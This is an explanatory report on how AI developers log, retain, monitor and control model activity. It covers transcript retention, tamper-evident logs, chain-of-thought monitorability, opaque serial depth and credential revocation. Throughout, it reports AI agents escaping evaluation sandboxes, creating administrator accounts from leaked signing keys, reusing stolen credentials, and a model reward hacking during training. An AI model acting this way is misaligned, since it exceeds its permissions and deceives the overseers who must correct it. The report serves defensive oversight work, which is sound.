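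OpenAI could find 20 exact times, so the information evidently wasn't all lost, and the omission could be reversed, though with difficulty. A timestamp takes up only a few bytes, which is negligible in a transcript of that length.

Some records were unreliable, and most of the transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' software containers sometimes restarted. To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 random messages between agents, which a separate system had stored, and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages and that, after allowing for gaps, it had records of a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

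Any company with two independent records of the same events can copy this check. Each month, it could pick 100 outgoing connections from its network log and look for them in the transcripts. If it finds 90, the transcripts probably capture between about 84% and 96% of all connections, an estimate precise enough to reveal a serious gap in the transcripts.

The table lists fields that an investigator is likely to need, and what happens if nobody recorded them.

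| Field | What it is for | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each action | Putting events in order and matching them with other organisations' logs | Estimates, at best |
| Identifiers for the conversation, the run and any agent that started it | Joining separate requests into one piece of work | Guesses from timing and wording |
| Every tool call and its full result | Finding out what the model did outside the conversation | Usually lost |
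| Network connections actually made | Finding runs that reached places they shouldn't have | Lost, unless a network log exists |
| Exact model version, instructions and sampling settings | Running the model again from the same point | Sometimes recoverable from release records |
| Safeguards switched on, with their versions and thresholds | Telling a safeguard that failed from one that was off | Recoverable only if the company keeps old configurations |
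| Monitor scores, including those below the threshold | Estimating what a different threshold would have caught | Recoverable if the text and the old monitor both still exist |

The log's network field has to record observed network access. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that Claude had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that this was wrong. A log that copied "no internet" from the configuration would have repeated the mistake in thousands of records and made the search harder.

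Complete records also let investigators test explanations of a model's behaviour. In July Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their chains of thought. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the stored transcript and edited the evidence it saw. The model's behaviour hardly changed when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have based such strong claims on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

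This kind of experiment needs every tool result up to the restart point and the same version of the model. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but a version number in a log is useful for these experiments only if somebody can still run that version.

### Where records live and who can alter them

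A log that an AI agent can edit is weak evidence about the agent, and a log that an administrator can edit is weak evidence about the administrator. *Append-only* storage addresses both problems by accepting new records and refusing changes to old ones. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. A program outside the agent's container passes on the agent's tool calls and sends a copy of each to a separate log service. It does so immediately, so a restart of the container loses little.
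2. The sending program's account on the log service has permission to add records and nothing else.
3. The storage system puts a lock on each record until a set date. Until then even an administrator cannot change or delete it.
4. The people who run the log service are not the people who run the agents, and the service also records who reads what.

A lock that prevents anyone from deleting logs before a set date is hard to reverse. If somebody logs a customer's medical details by mistake, the company may have to keep them until that date. Some storage services let a team lengthen a lock but never shorten it, so the team should start with short locks and extend them as it gains confidence.

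*Hash chaining* makes tampering visible, even to people who don't trust the storage. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a record of any length into a short string, called its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two different records that share one. The log service combines each new record with the hash before it:

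*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and all earlier ones.

Suppose a toy hash rule starts from 0 and, for each record, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record and keeps the last two digits. The records 12, 40 and 33 give the hashes 12, 24 and 01. If somebody later changes the first record from 12 to 13, the hashes become 13, 31 and 50. Anyone who wrote down the original final hash, 01, can tell that something has changed. A forger could easily adjust another record to get back to 01 in this toy version, but a real hash function makes that impractical.

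A forger who controls the whole log can still change a record and recalculate every hash after it. To expose such changes, the log service sends its latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents. An auditor can later recalculate the chain and compare it with the outside party's copy. Changes to records added since the last copy would still go unnoticed. For large logs, engineers often arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets an auditor confirm one record among a million with about 20 hashes instead of recalculating the whole chain.

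Hash chaining can't restore an altered record, protect against a record that was false when it arrived, or reveal an event that nobody sent. Numbering events at the source helps with the last problem, because an auditor who sees events 4,117 and 4,119 knows to ask about 4,118.

If the chain contains the text of each conversation, deleting one conversation makes the rest impossible to verify. A better design encrypts each record with its own key and builds the chain from the encrypted versions. When the retention window ends, the company destroys the key. Nobody can read the record any more, but an auditor can still check the chain. A company that wants this design should build it before launch, because converting an old log means rewriting the records the chain is supposed to protect.

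### How long to keep them

A retention window is long enough if somebody discovers the problem before the log expires. Suppose that a hidden incident has the same chance of discovery every day, and that the average delay is *m* days. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that the log still exists at discovery is

P = 1 − e^(−*w*/*m*)

where *w* is the retention window in days. With an average delay of 40 days, a 30-day window gives 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. The next table also shows the result for an average delay of 120 days.

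| Retention window | Log still exists, average delay 40 days | Log still exists, average delay 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 53% | 22% |
| 90 days | 89% | 53% |
| 180 days | 99% | 78% |
| 365 days | over 99.9% | 95% |

With the 40-day average, extending retention from 30 to 90 days adds 37 percentage points, and extending it from 90 to 180 adds only 9 more. A team that accepted the 40-day average could reasonably keep logs for just 90 days.

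The delays on public record are longer than that. The model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18. According to a police statement quoted by ABC News, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The April incidents came to light on July 24, after 85 to 114 days. Staff found the January incident in August, at least 182 days later (January 31 to August 1), so a 180-day window would have been too short. These are a few cases from one company, and incidents caught within the hour seldom make the news. Still, they suggest that 40 days is optimistic for anything the monitors miss.

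If a company puts its own average delay in discovering incidents into the formula, a short retention window will look better than it is. Searches of logs that are deleted after 30 days can't find older incidents, so the measured delay will be short even if the true delay is long. The average also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

The assumption of a constant daily chance of discovery is also crude, because discoveries tend to cluster after somebody decides to look. In a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress noted that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had disclosed its incident a month later, Anthropic might well have found its own a month later too. Regular searches of old transcripts would make the delay depend less on other companies'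 news, but a quarterly search requires keeping transcripts for comfortably longer than a quarter.

Investigators also need records after an incident is discovered. METR first arrived at OpenAI on July 29 and received its most complete set of transcripts on its third visit, on August 15 and 16. Under a plain 30-day rule, every record of the events of July 7 to 13 would have expired by August 12. Companies avoid this with a *hold*, an instruction that stops deletion for a chosen set of records. An on-call engineer should be able to place a hold within minutes and without approval, because an unnecessary hold is easy to lift.

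### The case for deleting

Storage cost is a weak reason to keep logs only briefly, at least for text. If a company handles 10 million conversations a day at 20 kilobytes each, 180 days of them take up 36,000 gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs $720 a month. Long agent transcripts take up far more space, but even then cost is unlikely to be the main factor in how long to keep them.

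Leaks are a much better argument, because a company can't undo the theft of a log, just as it can't recreate a missing one. In the same example, a thief who copies everything gets 300 million conversations under a 30-day window and 1.8 billion under a 180-day one. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so the harm could be large and permanent. The advice to record first and delete later therefore fails for fields that would do serious damage if leaked and would rarely help an investigator. The logging program should strip out passwords, for example, before it writes the record.

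Privacy law also limits how long a company can keep logs that contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to keep such data only for as long as its purpose requires, and gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as legal claims. The possibility of needing the data one day is a poor statement of purpose. A company that wants to keep data for 180 days for safety investigations should write down why 90 days would not be enough, and it could use the discovery delays above as evidence.

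A court can also stop a company from deleting its logs. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had been removing deleted chats within 30 days, and now had to keep many of them indefinitely. The duty to save new chats ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give 20 million de-identified conversations to the news organisations suing it. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because there was nothing to preserve. Stored logs can usually be deleted later, but engineers should allow for the possibility that a court may delay scheduled deletion.

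These objections apply much more strongly to customers' conversations than to a company's own tests. Every long delay described above involved evaluations or internal use, where no customer had typed anything private. It seems reasonable to keep transcripts from evaluations and internal use for a year or more, and customer conversations for much less. But evaluation transcripts can still contain other people's secrets. Anthropic found that in one of the April runs, Claude had obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a real company's data.

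Many companies are tempted to keep flagged conversations for a long time and delete the rest quickly. This helps with misuse that a monitor has noticed but can't yet explain, but not with incidents that the monitors missed, which are the ones that take months to find. Keeping a small random sample of unflagged conversations for longer would at least show how common these misses are, although the records of most missed incidents would still be deleted.

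### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act sets a minimum for logging in AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

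Article 19 covers the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and Article 26 covers the deployer, which uses it. Each must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

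Six months is a sensible minimum by the calculation above, though the January incident would have outlasted it. The Act's duty to report serious incidents also depends on the logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that logs little will know less and have less to report, which gives it an incentive to keep logging little. A minimum standard for logging partly removes that incentive.

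The split between provider and deployer can confuse a company about its logging duties when it builds on somebody else's model. Suppose a firm sells a tool that screens job applicants by sending each application to a general-purpose model. The firm is probably the provider of a high-risk system, and it needs six months of logs. The model's developer may delete its own copy after 30 days without breaking any rule. The firm therefore has to record the requests and answers on its own servers from the first day, because the developer's copy may be gone by the time a rejected applicant complains.

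## Monitoring: which choices can be changed after training

*Monitorability* is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing and why from the evidence it leaves. Even a complete log is of little use if monitorability is low. Engineers can improve a monitor at any time, but a monitor can only use what the model writes and does, and training largely determines how much of the model's reasoning appears in writing.

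Monitoring choices fall into three layers according to what it takes to change them.

| Layer | Examples | What a change takes | Usual class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Alert threshold, the monitor's instructions, the model that does the monitoring | Minutes to days | Reversible |
| Coverage and blocking | Which jobs the monitor reads, whether it can stop an action before it runs | Weeks of engineering, sometimes with other work paused | Costly to reverse |
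| Exposure | Whether the model reasons in readable text, and how much that text reveals | An earlier checkpoint or a new model | Costly to reverse or irreversible |

### Settings

A monitor built on a language model follows written instructions, which an engineer can edit as easily as the threshold. Replacing the monitoring model takes longer, because a new model may score the same conversation differently, in which case the old threshold no longer applies. The team should keep a few hundred transcripts with known answers and run the new monitor on them to reset the threshold before switching. If it also keeps the old monitor available, it can switch back the same day.

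Developers can also run an improved monitor on old transcripts, which can reveal what an earlier monitor missed, though it can't undo harm. After its July disclosures, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations, looking for models that had broken out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which tests run. It found no breakouts from its own sandbox tooling, but it did find misconfigurations that models had used.

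A monitor setting becomes much harder to reverse if the monitor's output affects training. If a training run penalises everything the monitor flags, the model may learn to avoid flags instead of avoiding the behaviour, and changing the threshold afterwards won't remove what it learned. Anthropic built a classifier to detect escape attempts during evaluations and modified the version for training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

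### Coverage and blocking

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI monitored its employees' coding work with AI and many of its training runs, according to its system card for Astra. It did not monitor the evaluations behind the break-in. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at the company, explained on X that it had "mistakenly considered our sandboxing good enough" to keep models under evaluation from doing harm outside. A commenter quotes the exchange under *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. According to the commenter, the monitoring worked only for jobs run through OpenAI's coding application, Codex, so the evaluations lacked the necessary infrastructure. That account omits the monitored training runs described in the system card, but both sources indicate that OpenAI later extended monitoring to evaluations.

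Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and its coverage was worst for evaluations that outside partners ran. To close the gap, Anthropic had to pause outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review or an updated classifier at the end of August.

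A monitor that blocks actions is harder to add than one that only reads transcripts, because it has to sit between the model and its tools. A read-only monitor can work from a copy of the transcript without delaying the model. When a monitor can block, each action it checks has to wait for the result. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and each check takes two seconds, the checks add ten minutes. If the monitor checks only the 30 calls that reach outside the sandbox, they add one minute. Engineers also have to decide whether actions go ahead when the monitor is down.

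Before launch, a team that isn't ready to block actions can still build a point where the system can hold them, and set it to let every action through. Turning on blocking later is then mostly a change of settings.

Outsiders can easily overestimate how much a company's monitoring covers. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Limited capability protects only temporarily, so a company that relies on it needs to finish the slow engineering before its models improve.

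### Why a chain of thought is readable

A language model produces text one token at a time by passing numbers through a stack of layers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back on the next pass.

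Monitoring is possible because a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can pass information from its upper layers back to its lower ones only as written tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, concludes that a sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned language from human writing.

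"Chain of Thought Monitorability" distinguishes the *necessity* of thinking out loud from the *propensity* to do so. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy task from habit, but training could remove that habit. On a task too hard to solve in a single forward pass, the model has to write some of its reasoning down. Even then, the text need not contain all the reasoning, and some harmful actions take so little reasoning that the model may not have to write any of it down.

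Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text threatens this arrangement. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward depends only on the result, so making the reasoning look good does not directly increase it. If a company also penalises suspicious-looking thoughts, the model can score better by changing its wording without changing its behaviour. A penalty on length can remove steps that an overseer needed. Even rewarding answers for looking good may affect the reasoning somewhat, because the same weights produce both.

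Showing the reasoning to customers may create pressure to tidy it up. In a January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declined to recommend public disclosure for that reason.

A company that has kept the reasoning text out of its rewards can start training on it at any time, but undoing that training is harder. Korbak and colleagues allow that supervising the reasoning might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. Unless a team has good evidence of that benefit, though, it should keep the text out of its rewards.

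### How fragile is it?

The position paper makes a theoretical argument and supports it with examples of monitors catching misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, set out to measure the property on OpenAI's models and several others. A second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first one did, in three kinds of test:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
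- **Process.** The model solves a problem that has only a few known solutions, and the monitor looks for evidence that it used one of them.
- **Outcome-property.** The researchers can verify some fact about the result. If a model passes the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor looks for signs of that.

The intervention tests have to allow for the chance that a model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. If it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of every 85 such answers, or 71%. A monitor that flags at least 71% of them gets the maximum sensitivity score.

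The overall score is generally the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it allows fair comparisons between models. But it is a poor guide to workload. A monitor with both rates at 99% scores 0.98, but if 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

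Guan and colleagues found that monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the largest scale then in use. When they deliberately put reward pressure on the reasoning text, their tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability.

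They found that a company can often increase exposure without new training by replacing a large model set to think briefly with a smaller one set to think longer. This greatly improves monitorability for a small loss of capability, but the company pays for more computing, which they call a "monitorability tax". The choice is easy to reverse, at least until customers come to rely on the faster model.

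In September 2026, OpenAI evaluated Astra on a suite based on the same tests and found its chain of thought less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the difference came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that left out evidence, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more.

OpenAI also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. High controllability is a warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may be able to shape it for other purposes. When the reasoning ran from 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning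 text. Leaving the text out of the rewards is sensible but may therefore not be enough.

The argument from necessity held up better. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text. But Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning, so the argument now applies to fewer tasks. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

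In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. Models that predict text better before reinforcement learning also reason better without writing out their reasoning, and both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their chains of thought. The researchers acknowledge that these are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Still, OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate the problem, because monitorability is central to its safety cases, which are structured arguments that training is safe. The finding that training did little damage to monitorability probably held for 2025 models, but a developer shouldn't assume it holds for a new one.

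Outside experts had expected some decline. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, draws on 25 interviews with people in AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and concludes that the present foundations of oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. The report relies on expert judgement rather than measurement, but it appeared in May, four months before OpenAI published Astra's results.

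The experts disagreed about what would happen next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four disputes:

- whether architectures that reason without text will take over
- whether watching and controlling actions will be enough to prevent harm
- whether staged temptations to misbehave reveal anything about real use
- whether training models to support oversight will carry over to real use

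The dispute over whether monitoring actions is enough matters most for reversibility, because if it is, a company could tolerate losing a model's readable reasoning. OpenAI's tests suggest that the answer depends on the type of harm. A monitor can often recognise a highly destructive action without seeing the reasoning behind it. But if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions may not show whether it tried and failed or deliberately underperformed. Losing the readable reasoning would therefore especially weaken the tests that companies use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

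### Opaque serial depth

Architecture can remove readable reasoning more thoroughly than a badly chosen reward can. Some experimental models feed *vectors* (lists of numbers) back into themselves instead of writing words. *Opaque serial depth* measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows. It is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable text.

When a 100-layer model reasons in text, its longest unreadable chain of computation is one pass through the layers, or about 100 layer-steps, no matter how many words it writes. If engineers change it to feed its final vector back into the first layer for 50 steps before it writes anything, the longest chain becomes 100 × 50 = 5,000 layer-steps. An overseer can read nothing during those 50 steps, in which the text version would have produced up to 50 tokens.

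Layers differ between designs, so Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* counts basic operations instead, building on earlier work at Google DeepMind. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

*D* = *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, *n* is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, *d* = 8,192 and *n* = 131,072, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100. Feeding vectors back for 50 steps multiplies the total by 50, to 430,000. Redwood Research found no open-source model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

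A team can calculate this number before training starts, while the architecture is still relatively easy to change. After training, the weights are tied to that architecture, so a team that wants a different one may have to train another model. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until other tools offer similar insight.

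Depth stays the same when developers penalise the reasoning text, even if the penalty makes the text useless. Depth can also be misleadingly high, as it is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Redwood Research attributes this to a flaw in its own definition of depth. Depth is useful for rejecting a risky design early, but developers still have to test the trained model.

### Astra's architecture and a proposal for reporting

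Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of it as a *looped transformer*, a design also called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* that such a model runs data through the same block of layers several times without writing anything between passes. Studies have found that looping can match a standard model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing.

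Raschka considers the alarm overblown, since looping only reuses layers. His example is Nanbeige, a small model that runs its 22-layer stack twice and so behaves roughly like a 44-layer model, far short of 5,000 layer-steps. In response to the report, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible. According to the LessWrong essay, Pachocki also said that Astra's hidden depth was not substantially larger than that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The essay's estimate that Astra uses three or four loops is speculation.

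OpenAI and Redwood Research disagree about whether looping contributed to Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in controllability. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI's view deserves some weight because it can run experiments that outsiders can't, but outsiders can't check that view without more information.

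Looping may also be unusually easy to increase later. The LessWrong essay raises the possibility that a company trains a model for many loops, releases it with a few, and then raises the number under competitive pressure. The experimental model Huginn kept working at 64 loops, more than it normally used in training, though other looped models became unpredictable beyond their training range. If an increase works, it is a quick change of settings. Reversing it would be just as quick technically, but customers would lose whatever performance the extra loops had given them.

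Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks AI companies to do three things:

1. **Report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow.** An outside evaluator would verify the rough spread of opaque serial depth across all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough, so the evaluator wouldn't have to see the designs.
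2. **Share evidence about monitorability.** Companies would test how well their models can reason without showing it, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own tests and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets.
3. **Publish a policy on architecture.** It would say which designs the company considers risky, what evidence would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

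The proposal helps reversibility most by including internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a prototype much more cheaply than a design it has already built a product on. Companies would have to reveal some intellectual property, which Redwood Research accepts as a worthwhile tradeoff. A company might reasonably fear that rivals would copy an efficient design. Redwood Research suggests reporting depth as a multiple of a known open model's depth, which would reveal less.

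### What a checkpoint can restore

In February 2026, Anthropic used a checkpoint to undo a training mistake. During reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model was earning rewards without properly doing its tasks. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive caveats to score better on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned this behavior, and changed the training environments to prevent it from learning it again.

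The second step was necessary because restoring a checkpoint resets the weights but doesn't remove what caused the habit. If training resumes with the same tasks and rewards, the model may well learn it again.

Anthropic lost only three days because it noticed early. If a problem begins on day 10 of a run and the team finds it on day 50, going back discards 40 days of training. In an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic noticed a tendency to cheat only late in training. A team also needs a checkpoint from before the problem began. If it keeps only the last 14 days of checkpoints and the problem began 20 days ago, it has none. One sensible schedule is to keep frequent checkpoints from the past week and one per week from the whole run.

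Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It tries hard to avoid this because such training may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. The software behind its training environments had grown messy over time, and several misconfigurations in it caused the error. The company was also producing new environments faster than it could check them.

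In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and added technical protections against training on the chain of thought. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could cheat, and reinstated them only after they had been repaired and had passed a new review. Some flawed environments still got through afterwards, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

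The freeze prevented the same errors in later training, but it couldn't remove what a model had already learned in earlier runs. Only restoring a checkpoint from before the accident can do that, and only for that model. Restoring it doesn't change other models trained on the affected model's output, or withdraw a model that customers are already using. If the problem began with the choice of architecture, every checkpoint in the run has it.

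Checkpoints can protect monitorability only if the team measures it during training. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines, which would usually mean accepting a less capable model. OpenAI released Astra despite its decline in monitorability, saying that Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor. It also said it would not accept further losses beyond a limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Such a limit is easiest to keep if the team sets it before the run and tests checkpoints against it every few days, so that going back loses days of training instead of months.

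## Access controls: permissions can be revoked, copies cannot

A company can return to an earlier checkpoint only because it controls its own copies of the model. Access controls determine who else can obtain a copy and what people and programs can do with the systems around the model.

Granting access may be only partly reversible. An administrator can withdraw a permission in minutes, but its holder may already have copied files, learned something useful or changed the system, and withdrawing the permission undoes none of that. Before granting access, a team should therefore ask what the holder could copy or learn and what lasting changes the holder could make.

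### What revocation restores

| Holder | What revocation restores | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Control over future use of the account | Copied files, knowledge, and any accounts or scheduled jobs the employee set up |
| Automated agent | Control over that one credential | Other credentials the agent found, accounts it created, settings it changed |
| Outside tester | Control over further tests | Notes, saved answers, knowledge of the model's weaknesses |
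| Customer of a hosted model | Control over further requests | Everything the model already wrote, and any harm done with it |
| Holder of the weights | At most, the legal right to use them | The whole model, which the holder can still run, alter and pass on |

Closing an employee's account is the easiest case, but even that may not end all of their access. Many systems check permissions only at login, so an open session may continue for hours unless the administrator ends it too. Someone also has to look for anything the employee created, such as a second account or a nightly job that copies data, which is quick with a good log.

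Agents are harder to shut out because they can make many changes quickly. In early July 2026, OpenAI revoked credentials that agents had obtained on an internal service and rebuilt the service, but agents soon got in through a different flaw. On July 19, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A service uses a signing key to mark credentials as genuine. Anyone who has the key can keep making new credentials until the company replaces it, so revoking them one at a time achieves little. OpenAI also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

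Outside testers have credentials that the AI company doesn't fully control. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online forum gained access that same day through a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They were reportedly still using it two weeks later. Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence of any effect beyond the contractor's environment. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could end the access by cancelling credentials, which would not have worked if the group had copied the weights.

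A company can reduce what testers take away by having them work on its premises, as OpenAI did for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also reserved the right to redact non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the published report, though METR's private report contained over 100. These limits protect trade secrets, but they also give the company some control over what the public learns about its failures. METR partly addressed this by stating at the top of its report whether OpenAI had redacted anything important without an explicit note.

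A provider can quickly end customers' access to a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider can revoke one group's access only if it can identify the group's members. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after customers had gone 19 days without models they may have built products on.

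### Designs that keep access reversible

*Short-lived credentials* expire without anyone having to revoke them. If a thief steals a credential at a random point in its life, the average time left is 45 days for a 90-day credential and 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. In July, OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Expired credentials would have been useless to them. However, a short lifetime doesn't help much if the thief can renew the credential or needs only ten minutes to copy a file. Short lifetimes also make every program depend on the renewal service, so that service needs a backup.

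Under *least privilege*, each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. This limits both the possible damage and the disruption from revoking access. A company can't revoke a shared credential for one holder without cutting off the others, and its logs may not show which holder misused it. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the internal service that agents broke into, and OpenAI stopped giving that credential to new workloads in July.

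Least privilege also applies to time. An engineer who needs customer data twice a year can request access for an hour each time, instead of having *standing access*, which stays on between uses. Similarly, Anthropic asks outside testers to keep the key for its API outside the sandbox where the model works. A small program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the agent can do its task without having a credential to copy.

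Blocking outbound network traffic by default makes copying harder, which matters most for weights because a company can't recall them. Engineers can then open connections to approved destinations as teams need them. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. Limiting the connection to one megabit per second would extend that to about 93 days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing the theft.

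The block has to cover indirect routes too. The agents in July had no direct internet access, but they exploited a flaw in a shared service that did. OpenAI has since restricted routes through shared services and added controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

A hosted service keeps the model on the company's computers, so customers receive only its answers. The company can fix a fault for everybody or withdraw the model. A customer can still save the answers and use them to train a similar model, so hosting reduces copying but does not eliminate it.

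### Starting narrow or starting broad

If a team grants too little access, it usually finds out the same day, because somebody can't do their work and complains. Nobody complains about having too much access, so an unused permission remains until an audit finds it or an attacker uses it, and by then other programs may depend on it. Narrow access is therefore the better starting point when a team is unsure, provided people can quickly get more. If approval takes two weeks, employees will be tempted to share accounts, which leaves the company with worse control than before.

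In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both narrowed access that people and programs already had, which took considerable work. In early April, after concluding that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and retired old configurations and shared internal services. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of two months on this, it took about 25 person-years, not counting the delay to new features.

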